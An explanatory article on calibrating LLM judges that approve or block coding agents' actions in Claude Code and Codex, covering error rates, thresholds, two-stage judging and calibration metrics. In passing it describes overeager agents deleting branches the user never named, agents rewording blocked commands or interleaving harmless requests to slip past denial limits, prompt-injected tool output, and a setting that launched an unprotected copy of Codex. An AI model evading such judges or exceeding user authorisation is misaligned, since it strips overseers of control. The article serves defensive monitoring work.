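# Calibrating an LLM judge that vets agent actions: false positives, thresholds and what reported error rates show

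## What does a judge of agent actions do, and what does it mean to calibrate it?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, edit files, request web pages and send messages, usually over many steps to complete a user's task. Some of those steps can do irreversible damage. Coding agents have traditionally waited for a person to approve each risky step. Newer set-ups give that decision to a second language model, the judge, which receives the proposed action with some context and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic calls its judge a classifier, OpenAI uses the term reviewer, and research papers also use guard, gate or approver.

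The usual argument for a judge is that people approve almost everything. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Fixed rules, which match the text of a command against forbidden patterns, need less compute than a judge and do well against familiar attacks. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system that adds a judge to such rules, reports that the rules alone classified 95.4% of 630 actions correctly. On a collection of mainly semantic attacks, where the harm lies in what an action means rather than how it looks, the rules' accuracy fell to 48.1%, while four different judges reached 83.6–85.2%.

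### One action in two systems

In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project in the version-control system git). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched a group of them, and issued a command to delete that group.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a judge replaces the permission prompts. Anthropic made this mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists the checks on each action in order. The user's own rules come first, and with some exceptions, a matching allow, ask or deny rule decides the outcome immediately. Read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory then pass without review, apart from writes to certain protected paths. Listing the branches is read-only, so it would pass at this step. The delete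 command is a shell command that changes something, so it goes to the judge unless the user has written a rule for it.

The judge receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions (CLAUDE.md) and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the tool results. In the branch case, the judge therefore sees the words "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches that the agent read in between. Anthropic removes the prose because an agent could otherwise talk the judge into a bad decision, and the tool results because they can carry hostile instructions. As a result, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up a name the user never mentioned or made it up. When Anthropic tried giving the judge the fuller transcript, it did worse on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions, though that set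 had only 52 cases in the published results. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the judge the result.

The judge decides whether to allow or block an action in up to two stages. After a block, the agent also gets a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Anthropic says the judge should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

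OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its checkpoint at the boundary of a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on where commands may write and whether they may reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions that stay inside those limits run without review. When the agent asks to cross the boundary and Auto-review is switched on, the request goes to a judge instead of a person. Deleting a remote branch needs the network, which is off by default, so this action would reach the judge. Deleting a local branch would too, since Codex keeps a project's `.git` directory read-only inside the sandbox. But a shell command that deletes an ordinary source file in the project runs unreviewed in Codex's default sandbox, whereas auto mode would normally send it to its judge.

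Codex's judge also gets different material, a compact transcript with the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. The transcript excludes hidden reasoning. This judge would therefore probably have the list of branches, including any text an attacker had planted in it. It can run its own read-only checks to fill gaps, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

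The judge gives a written rationale with its verdict and sometimes two grades, one for the risk of the action and one for how far the user authorised it. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, lists risk grades from low to critical and authorisation grades from unknown to high. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where policy allows, critical ones never do, and a high-risk action needs enough user authorisation and no deny rule against it. If the judge rates the branch deletion as high-risk, the deletion can go ahead only if "clean up old branches" is enough authorisation.

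If the judge fails to produce a verdict, for example because its answer is unreadable, neither system runs the action. This looks like a block to the user, but the judge has not made a decision, so it is more accurate to count these cases separately from actual blocks.

The judge's position in the system also determines which actions its error rates cover. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which approved 713 and denied 7. The seven denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions. Actions that skip the judge also aren't counted among its errors. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows rules that let routine commands for inspecting pull requests and servers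 run outside the sandbox without approval. Claude Code also follows narrow allow rules, and Anthropic's *auto mode config* warns that such a rule can let a destructive argument through without it reaching the judge.

### Why the text of a command is not enough

Content moderation is an older, related task in which a model labels a message harmful or harmless, mostly from its words. A judge of agent actions often cannot rely mostly on the words of a command, because they leave out two things it needs.

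The judge's decision depends partly on what the user authorised. A force-push in git, for example, overwrites the history stored on a server. Under Anthropic's rules, a user authorises one by saying "force-push this branch" but not by saying "clean up the repo". Even "you can force-push" does not lift the block, because the user must also name the branch.

The other is what the command will do when it runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, a standard way to clear out old build files and compile again. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. It might remove the build directory in one workspace and the source code and whole git history in another, but a judge that sees only the command text gets the same input both times. They propose running the command first in a container that they can roll back, then giving the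 judge a short report of what changed. They tested this on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one that had the same request and the same command. Judges that relied on text tended to block both tasks in a pair. A report of effects is still not enough on its own, because one user may want a deletion that would be a disaster for another.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well moderation models judge agent behaviour, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only when a model catches most unsafe cases and raises few false alarms. On complete records of agent sessions, three moderation-style guards averaged between 16 and 33, while the general model GPT-5.4 averaged 84 and the team's own small, specialised judge, also called StepGuard, averaged 83. On single steps, the guards' results depended on the test set. They scored 0, 10 and 26 on one set, where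 GPT-5.4 scored 90, but 77 to 82 on the other, where they slightly beat it. This is probably because the sets come from different sources. The second appears to draw on AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious requests, which a text filter can recognise. The first appears to draw on AgentDojo, where the request is innocent but a tool's output contains hidden malicious instructions.

Anthropic's experiments also suggest that authorisation is the hard part. A version of its judge that saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the released version, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user's consent covered it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this weakness with 128 prompts for tasks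 where the user's aim is clear but the target, the scope or the risk is not.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 actions, and suppose someone knows the right answer for each of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Judge blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or unauthorised | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless and authorised | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

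From here on, "dangerous" includes unauthorised actions, and "harmless" means harmless and authorised. A false positive is a harmless action that the judge blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a dangerous action that it allows. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless actions that the judge blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of dangerous actions that it allows, 4 of 20, or 20%. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that it blocks, 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked actions that are dangerous, 16 of 65, or about 25%. The base rate is the share of all judged actions that are dangerous, 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

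It is easy to read an FPR of 5% as "5% of the blocks are wrong". In this table 75% of them are. The link between the two runs through the base rate. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go astray, calculates precision for a judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. At the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%, precision is about 60%. If 200 of 1,000 actions were dangerous instead of 20, and both error rates stayed the same, the precision of the judge in the table would rise from 25% to 80%.

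Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when dangerous actions are rare. The judge in the table decides 947 of 1,000 cases correctly, but a judge that allowed every action would get 980 right.

All these terms assume that a block is the "positive" result, just as a positive medical test means that the test found something. A team that thinks of its judge as an approver may count approvals as positives, which makes a wrongly approved action the false positive and swaps the names of the two error rates. Anthropic uses the definitions given here. Trębacz and colleagues avoid both terms and report an approval rate to show that the judge is usable and recall on dangerous cases to show that it is safe. A high number therefore means frequent approval on the first measure and frequent denial on the second. Anyone who compares figures across companies has to check which verdict each figure counts.

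The table also assumes that someone has labelled every action. Without labels, a log shows which actions the judge blocked but not which blocks were false positives. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two guards, one of which declined 25 proposed actions across ten ordinary tasks. The paper does not call these false positives, because an agent can propose a bad action during an innocent task.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

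Calling a judge calibrated may mean that someone has tuned its threshold, the level of suspicion at which it blocks. Tuning means moving the threshold until the FPR and FNR, which together make up the judge's operating point, are near a target. The threshold can be a number, as in the first version of Codex's reviewer, which OpenAI introduced in a code change titled *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)* and which allowed an action only if its risk score was below 80. It can also be set in words, as when Anthropic instructs the first stage of its judge to "err on the side of blocking". Zheng and colleagues also use "calibrate" to mean balancing the two kinds of error, but they do it by training the model with extra weight on whichever class of action it currently gets wrong more often.

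Statisticians use "calibration" in a different sense. A judge has probability calibration if its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the actions it scores at 0.8 are dangerous. This doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. The judge that Wu and colleagues built returns a confidence with each verdict. In one example, it blocked a dependency check with a confidence of 0.98 because the script had read a credentials file and tried to make an outside connection. That number is the judge's confidence in its verdict rather than a probability of danger, but the same test applies. One would gather many verdicts with a confidence of 0.98 and check whether about 98% were right. The test can't be applied to a judge that reports only allow or block, because it gives no scores.

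In the remaining sense, a judge is calibrated if its verdicts match those of human reviewers, who label each action in a sample "allow" or "block".

A judge can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose a judge gives every harmless action a score of 60 and every dangerous action a score of 90. A threshold of 80 separates them without error, but the scores are badly calibrated as probabilities, since none of the actions scored at 60 is dangerous. Now suppose a judge gives every action a score of 0.02 in a setting where 2% of actions are dangerous. Its scores are perfectly calibrated as probabilities, but the judge is useless because no threshold can separate dangerous actions from harmless ones.

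A judge's rate of agreement with people can be just as misleading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a judge that allowed everything would agree with those users 97% of the time.

The same post describes an experiment in which the judge was usually right but disagreed with most of the people tested. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937. The judge blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused, so the judge and the tester agreed in 247 cases, or 23%. Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code,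 so they may have had less reason to be careful than ordinary developers. Even so, the judge was right about 89% of these commands, and tuning it to match the testers' answers would have made it far worse.

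## What does a false positive cost, and how rare must it be?

All 1,053 commands in that experiment were dangerous, so it could measure misses but not false positives. In ordinary use, almost every action a judge checks is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate leads to many wrongful blocks over time. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode on its own employees' traffic, which is one wrongful block in every 250 harmless actions.

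### How often a session runs into a wrongful block

If a judge with false-positive rate *f* reviews *n* harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a session with 200 harmless actions and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, that is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. The table gives this chance for other rates and session lengths.

| FPR | 50 harmless actions | 200 harmless actions | 1,000 harmless actions |
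|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

If a team wants no more than one in ten of its 200-action sessions to have a wrongful block, it needs a false positive rate of about 0.05%, roughly an eighth of Anthropic's figure.

A team at the software company Gusto found a denial, right or wrong, in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story on Anthropic's product blog. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the judge is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the rate alone isn't enough to show that. A judge with an FPR of 0.4% would block something in about 10% of sessions if each session sent it 26 harmless actions, even if no agent ever tried anything dangerous.

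### Why most blocks can be wrong

Now assume that one judged action in 1,000 is dangerous. Take a judge with an FPR of 0.4% and a recall of 83%, the recall Anthropic obtained on its small set of overeager actions. Out of 100,000 judged actions, it blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 83 of about 483 blocks are correct, a precision of about 17%.

People who hear that a detector is "99.6% accurate on harmless actions" tend to expect most of its alarms to be right. They are ignoring how rare dangerous actions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small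 site that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records would have a precision of only 66%. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, its precision would be about 2%.

Recall hardly affects precision in this calculation. In Axelsson's example, lowering an intrusion detector's recall from 100% to 70% lowers its precision from 66% to 58%. Raising the recall of the judge above from 83% to 100% would raise its precision from 17% to only 20%, while cutting its FPR from 0.4% to 0.1% would raise precision to 45%. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation of email screening where 2% of messages were malicious or unwanted. Cutting the FPR from 0.8% to 0.6% reduced the number of wrongly flagged messages from 83 to 58 per 10,000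 and raised precision from 71% to 78%, with almost no change in recall.

A detector's precision looks higher on a test set made up mostly of bad cases than it would where bad cases are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97–99% for a detector of failed agent runs, but 87% of the runs in that test had failed. The paper warns that no real deployment has such a failure rate. If only 1% of runs failed and the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 5–13%.

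In the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) relays the advice to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. The judge above wrongly blocks about five actions for every dangerous one it stops. Whether five is too many depends on who has to deal with them. Axelsson assumed a single security officer who read the alarms and would soon learn to ignore them all. A judge's block goes first to the agent, which can't ignore it because the action doesn't run.

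### What happens after a block

In both Claude Code and Codex, the agent normally carries on after a block. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex passes the judge's rationale to the agent with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Claude Code gives its agent a similar instruction.

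Sometimes the safer alternative is the same action in a clearer form. Auto mode blocks a command that force-deletes a whole folder if the command names the folder only through a variable whose value isn't visible to the judge. According to Anthropic, the block clears when the agent reruns the command with the actual path written out. If the deletion was harmless, the false positive only made the agent rewrite one command.

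Anthropic says that a false positive usually leads to a single retry, and that the same error rate would be a serious problem if every wrongful block ended the session. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the agent found a safer path after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues also report that in OpenAI's internal use, the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials. They don't say how they decided what was acceptable or how long the detours took, so it is unclear how much a retry delays the agent or worsens its result.

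Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the judge. Suppose a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent rewords the same dangerous command after every block. If the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Verdicts on rewordings of one command are probably not independent, so the true figure should be lower, but the added risk is still a reason to limit retries.

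Both products have two such limits. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews in that turn. Codex needs the second limit because any verdict other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent could otherwise mix harmless requests with repeated attempts at a dangerous one without ever reaching three denials in a row.

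False positives would almost never trigger these limits if they were independent. At an FPR of 0.4%, three in a row would occur in about one in 79,000 sessions of 200 actions. When harmless work reaches a limit, the judge is probably repeating the same mistake. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the judge lacks context about the user's infrastructure, for example that a storage bucket belongs to the user's company. An average FPR can hide this problem, because most users may never see a wrongful block while a few see them constantly.

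A user can override a block, within limits. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can approve one for the agent to retry. In Codex, an override covers one retry of exactly the same action. The retry still goes to the judge, which receives the user's approval but can deny the action again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

A false positive can do more harm when nobody is there to respond. In Anthropic's original description of auto mode, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached a limit on blocked actions, so a few wrongful blocks could waste a night's work. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

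### Why a cheap error allows a stricter judge

The cost of a false positive affects where a team should set the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false positive. Blocking is the better choice when the expected cost of allowing the action, *pM*, is greater than the expected cost of blocking it, (1 − *p*)*F*. This is the case when

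*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a miss takes 1,000 minutes to repair. If a wrongful block stops the agent and someone needs 30 minutes to notice and restart it, the judge should block any action that is more than 2.9% likely to be dangerous. If the agent recovers by itself in one minute, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The lower threshold will cause more false positives, but each one will delay the agent by one minute instead of 30.

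This calculation is a simplification, because some false positives are more disruptive than others. A first block may only make the agent retry once, while a third in a row interrupts a person. A team tuning a threshold therefore needs to know both how often the judge blocks actions and how often those blocks reach a person. The calculation also assumes that blocking a dangerous action prevents all of the harm, which isn't true if the agent then gets the same result another way.

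### Approval fatigue

An evaluation of a judge has to compare its errors with those of the people it replaces. The 93% and 97% approval rates for Claude Code's permission prompts don't establish that people approve without reading, because a careful reviewer would also approve most prompts. If 99% of the proposed commands were harmless and wanted, a user who approved only 97% would be turning down some good ones.

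Anthropic supports its reading by noting that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that users pay more attention to plans. But they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, because rejecting a plan in Claude Code is how a user asks for changes to it.

A separate survey of 203 developers, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), also supports this. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than other developers, so warnings alone may not help much. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative.

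Part of the problem is that prompts often give users very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

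In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They became less vigilant over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no project of their own at stake. And the study covered only one kind of prompt, a clearly dangerous command, so it doesn't show how people and judges compare on doubtful cases such as "clean up old branches". The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog the next day that auto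 mode is better than constant approval prompts, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference may not be due to the judge, because users choose their own mode and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

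Sending every doubtful action to a person brings back the prompts that people stop reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as limited, with each request for help using up some of it. On that view, an unnecessary question makes the next answer less reliable. The paper's results on fatigue come from a model and have not yet been tested with real people.

### When users turn the checks off

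A false positive wastes time, and it can also irritate users into removing the checks. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command. Another 43% had allowed every command that starts a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission checks.

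Trębacz and colleagues found the same behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users had allowed all commands beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections off.

These users were reacting to manual prompts, which come far more often than a judge's blocks. The figures show that people will remove a check that annoys them, but not how many wrongful blocks would lead them to turn off a judge. Auto mode offers some protection against old habits because Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules while the mode is on, but users can still leave the mode.

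The benefit of a stricter judge can disappear if even a few users switch it off. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 83% to 90%, but the extra false positives lead 8% of users to switch the judge off. If those users' agents attempt as many dangerous actions as anyone else's, the judge now checks only 92% of dangerous actions and stops 90% of those. It therefore stops 82.8% of all dangerous actions, slightly less than before.

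A team can also reduce wrongful blocks without making the judge more lenient, by sending it fewer harmless actions. When too many mundane Codex actions need review, OpenAI advises users to let the agent write to the specific extra folders it needs and to allow precise commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. By the arithmetic above, at an FPR of 0.4%, cutting the harmless actions judged in a session from 200 to 50 lowers the chance of a wrongful block from 55% to 18%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would have the same effect. The exemptions have to be narrow because the judge doesn't review the actions they cover.

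## How is a judge's threshold set?

Exemptions change only which actions reach the judge. The threshold is how suspicious one of those actions must look before the judge blocks it. In an ordinary classifier, such as a spam filter, teams adjust the threshold by changing one number. A judge built on a language model may not produce a score, so teams also adjust it by changing its prompt, adding rounds of judging, or adding a third verdict between allowing and blocking.

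### Wording, scores and token probabilities

The most direct way to make a judge stricter or more lenient is to rewrite its prompt. A fixed part of auto mode's prompt explains how to work out what a command does and what the user authorised. Anthropic lets users edit three other parts, which list the infrastructure to trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. The default prompt has more than twenty block rules, and one of its exceptions covers installing packages that the project already declares. OpenAI keeps the default policy of Codex's judge in a public text file, and enterprises can replace the section about their own organisation.

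Rewording a judge's instructions gives only rough control over its threshold. A team can't weaken "err on the side of blocking" by 10%, so it has to write a new sentence, rerun the judge on labelled actions and measure the error rates. Anthropic tried rewording to correct its judge's tendency to treat a user's consent as covering more than it did, but found no change that did more good than harm.

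Changes to a prompt that shouldn't matter can also move the error rates. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators by asking them to choose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag". Some models were biased towards false alarms and others towards misses. Hu tried two prompt changes on four models and three test sets. Rewording the instructions left the direction of the bias unchanged in 11 of the 12 combinations. Swapping which letter meant "flag" reversed it in four of the 12, all from the same two models. These were small open models labelling text, and a newer judge may be less sensitive to such changes. Still, a team that edits its judge's prompt for any reason should measure both error rates again.

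A numeric cut-off can be moved, but it has only as many useful settings as the judge has different scores. The first version of Codex's reviewer blocked at 80, and its developers could have changed that to 70 or 90. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing. Across thousands of emails, it used only 11 values, five from 0 to 0.3 and six from 0.7 to 1, so moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 would change nothing. GPT-4o used ten values. BERT, a much smaller and older language model that the team trained on labelled emails, used 1,176.

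A model's internal probabilities can often provide a finer score. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses one. If a judge has to answer "yes" or "no", dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of both answers gives a score that can take almost any value between 0 and 1. The first stage of auto mode answers with a single token, so Anthropic could in principle compute such a score, but its account describes only the yes-or-no decision. Developers who rent a model over the internet often can't see these probabilities. Hu couldn't get them for GPT-5.4 mini because OpenAI's interface doesn't provide them.

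Without access to token probabilities, a team can run the judge several times with some randomness and average the scores. When Bista and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, one such run produced 33 distinct scores and the average of three runs produced 105. With the threshold set to keep the FPR below 1%, averaging raised recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the FPR stayed at about 0.5%. Averaging requires three model calls per item, which is a heavier burden for a judge that an agent has to wait for than for an email filter.

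### Two stages in auto mode

Auto mode's judge has two stages. The first answers yes (block) or no (allow) without reasoning, and that one word is usually the final decision. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the second stage gets the same input except for the final instruction, which now asks for careful reasoning, and its verdict decides. Anthropic measured the first stage alone and both stages together on three sets of actions.

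| | FPR, employees' real traffic (10,000 actions) | FNR, real overeager actions (52) | FNR, artificial attempts to send data out (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the FPR to about a twentieth of its previous value and more than doubled the FNR. Both changes follow from the design. The system blocks an action only if both stages reject it, so the second stage can only overturn blocks. A dangerous action that the first stage allows runs immediately, without second-stage review, so the pair's FNR can't be lower than the first stage's, however good the second stage is.

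The error rates of the pair are products. Let *f*₁ be the first stage's FPR and *f*₂ the share of its false positives that the second stage also blocks. Let *r*₁ be the first stage's recall and *r*₂ the share of the dangerous actions it catches that the second stage also blocks. Then

FPR of both = *f*₁ × *f*₂, and recall of both = *r*₁ × *r*₂.

Anthropic's figures give *f*₂ = 0.4 / 8.5, or about 5%, and *r*₂ = 83 / 93.4, or about 89%. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag 850 and the second would release 810 of them. The second stage also releases about 11% of the dangerous actions the first caught. On the set of 52, misses rise from three or four to about nine. These counts are small enough that the true rates could be quite different.

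Improving the second stage would help most, because it accounts for about 10.4 of the 17 percentage points of misses, while the first stage accounts for 6.6. Even if the second stage blocked every extra action that a perfect first stage passed on, well under half of the misses would be removed. The second stage's own misses depend on how it reasons about consent, and Anthropic has found no good way to fix that by changing the wording.

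The judge uses two stages because reasoning through every action would keep false positives low but would be slow and expensive. With two stages, fewer than one in ten harmless actions need the reasoning. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing. A team more worried about misses could instead use the second stage to recheck the actions that the first stage allowed. That would catch some misses and add false positives, but the reasoning would have to run on more than 90% of actions.

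Anthropic tuned the first stage to have higher recall than the second, using the same 52 overeager actions that appear in its results. A calibration set should be separate from the test set, because a threshold tends to perform better on the examples used to choose it than on new ones. The 6.6% may therefore be somewhat too low.

### Thresholds from costs

If a judge produces probabilities, a team can use the rule derived earlier and block an action when the probability of danger is at least *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false positive and *M* the loss from a miss. Suppose an agent sends emails to customers. Holding back a harmless email wastes five minutes, and correcting a bad one takes 495. The threshold is then 5 / 500, or 1%. The judge should hold back an email that is 2% likely to be bad, even though 98 out of 100 such emails are fine.

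The rule only works if the scores are calibrated probabilities. Suppose only one in 500 emails scored at 0.02 is really bad. Their true probability of danger is 0.2%, which is below the threshold, so the judge should let them through, but it holds them all back. Coarse scores cause a different problem. In the phishing test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no scores between 0 and 0.05, so thresholds of 1% and 4% would both block everything that doesn't score exactly zero.

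Teams can also compare costs without using probabilities, by working from measured error rates. Hu compares moderators by the average cost

*R* = (1 − *π*) × FPR + *π* × *λ* × FNR,

where *π* is the base rate and *λ* is how many times more a miss costs than a false positive. The formula applies equally well to the two versions of auto mode's judge. Assume that one judged action in 1,000 is dangerous. For every additional dangerous action that gets through, the second stage then prevents about 780 false positives. It is worth having if a miss costs less than 780 times as much as a false positive.

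In the earlier example, a miss takes 1,000 minutes to repair. If a false positive takes 30 minutes, the ratio is 33 and the second stage is clearly worth having. If the agent recovers in one minute, the ratio is 1,000 and, by the formula, the first stage alone is slightly better. But the average recovery would take longer than a minute at an FPR of 8.5%. A session with 200 harmless actions would have 17 false positives on average, close to the limit of twenty blocks at which auto mode pauses. If false positives were independent, about one such session in ten would also have three in a row and pause for that reason. People would then have to deal with many of the false positives, which would take far more than a minute each.

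### How well calibrated are current guard models?

The usual measure of probability calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, one compares the average score with the share of cases that turned out to be dangerous. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

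ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |observed share in bin *b* − average score in bin *b*|,

where *n*_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 means that the scores match the frequencies in every bin. Some researchers bin the model's confidence in its verdict instead and compare it with how often the verdict was right.

Hu used confidence in this way for six general language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.13 to 0.37. Four models built for moderation had a lower average ECE, 0.13 on test sets that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models. A model with a low ECE can still make many errors. Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of harmful items, more than any other.

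An average ECE can also hide very different results for harmless and harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.37 overall, but 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items with high confidence. Hu's test set was half harmful, so the two groups counted about equally. If nearly all items were harmless, Llama's ECE would approach 0.73, while OLMo's would fall from 0.13 towards its 0.06 on harmless items. OLMo would then look even better calibrated, although it would still miss 54% of the harmful items.

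*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tackles a related problem, estimating from the first few words of a chatbot's reply whether the full reply will be unsafe. The team compared the ProbGuard model with 13 existing methods across nine combinations of chatbot and test set. Llama Guard 3, a widely used moderation model, had ECEs between 0.23 and 0.42, while ProbGuard's were between 0.007 and 0.10. The comparison favours ProbGuard in two ways. First, ProbGuard was trained to predict how a reply will continue, while the existing moderation models label only the text they are given. Second, the "true" risk was the share of 16 sampled continuations that the team's own judge model called unsafe, and ProbGuard was trained on the same kind of target. Its low error therefore partly reflects agreement with that judge, which wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe replies as unsafe in a separate check.

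When dangerous actions are rare, the ECE can also be low even though a judge's high scores are badly wrong. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. It gives 9,900 harmless actions a score of 0.001 and the other 100, including all ten dangerous ones, a score of 0.9. Only 10% of the actions scored at 0.9 are dangerous, so that score is nine times too high. But these actions make up only 1% of the total, so they add just 0.008 to the ECE, which comes to about 0.009. This is far lower than the ECE of any model Hu tested.

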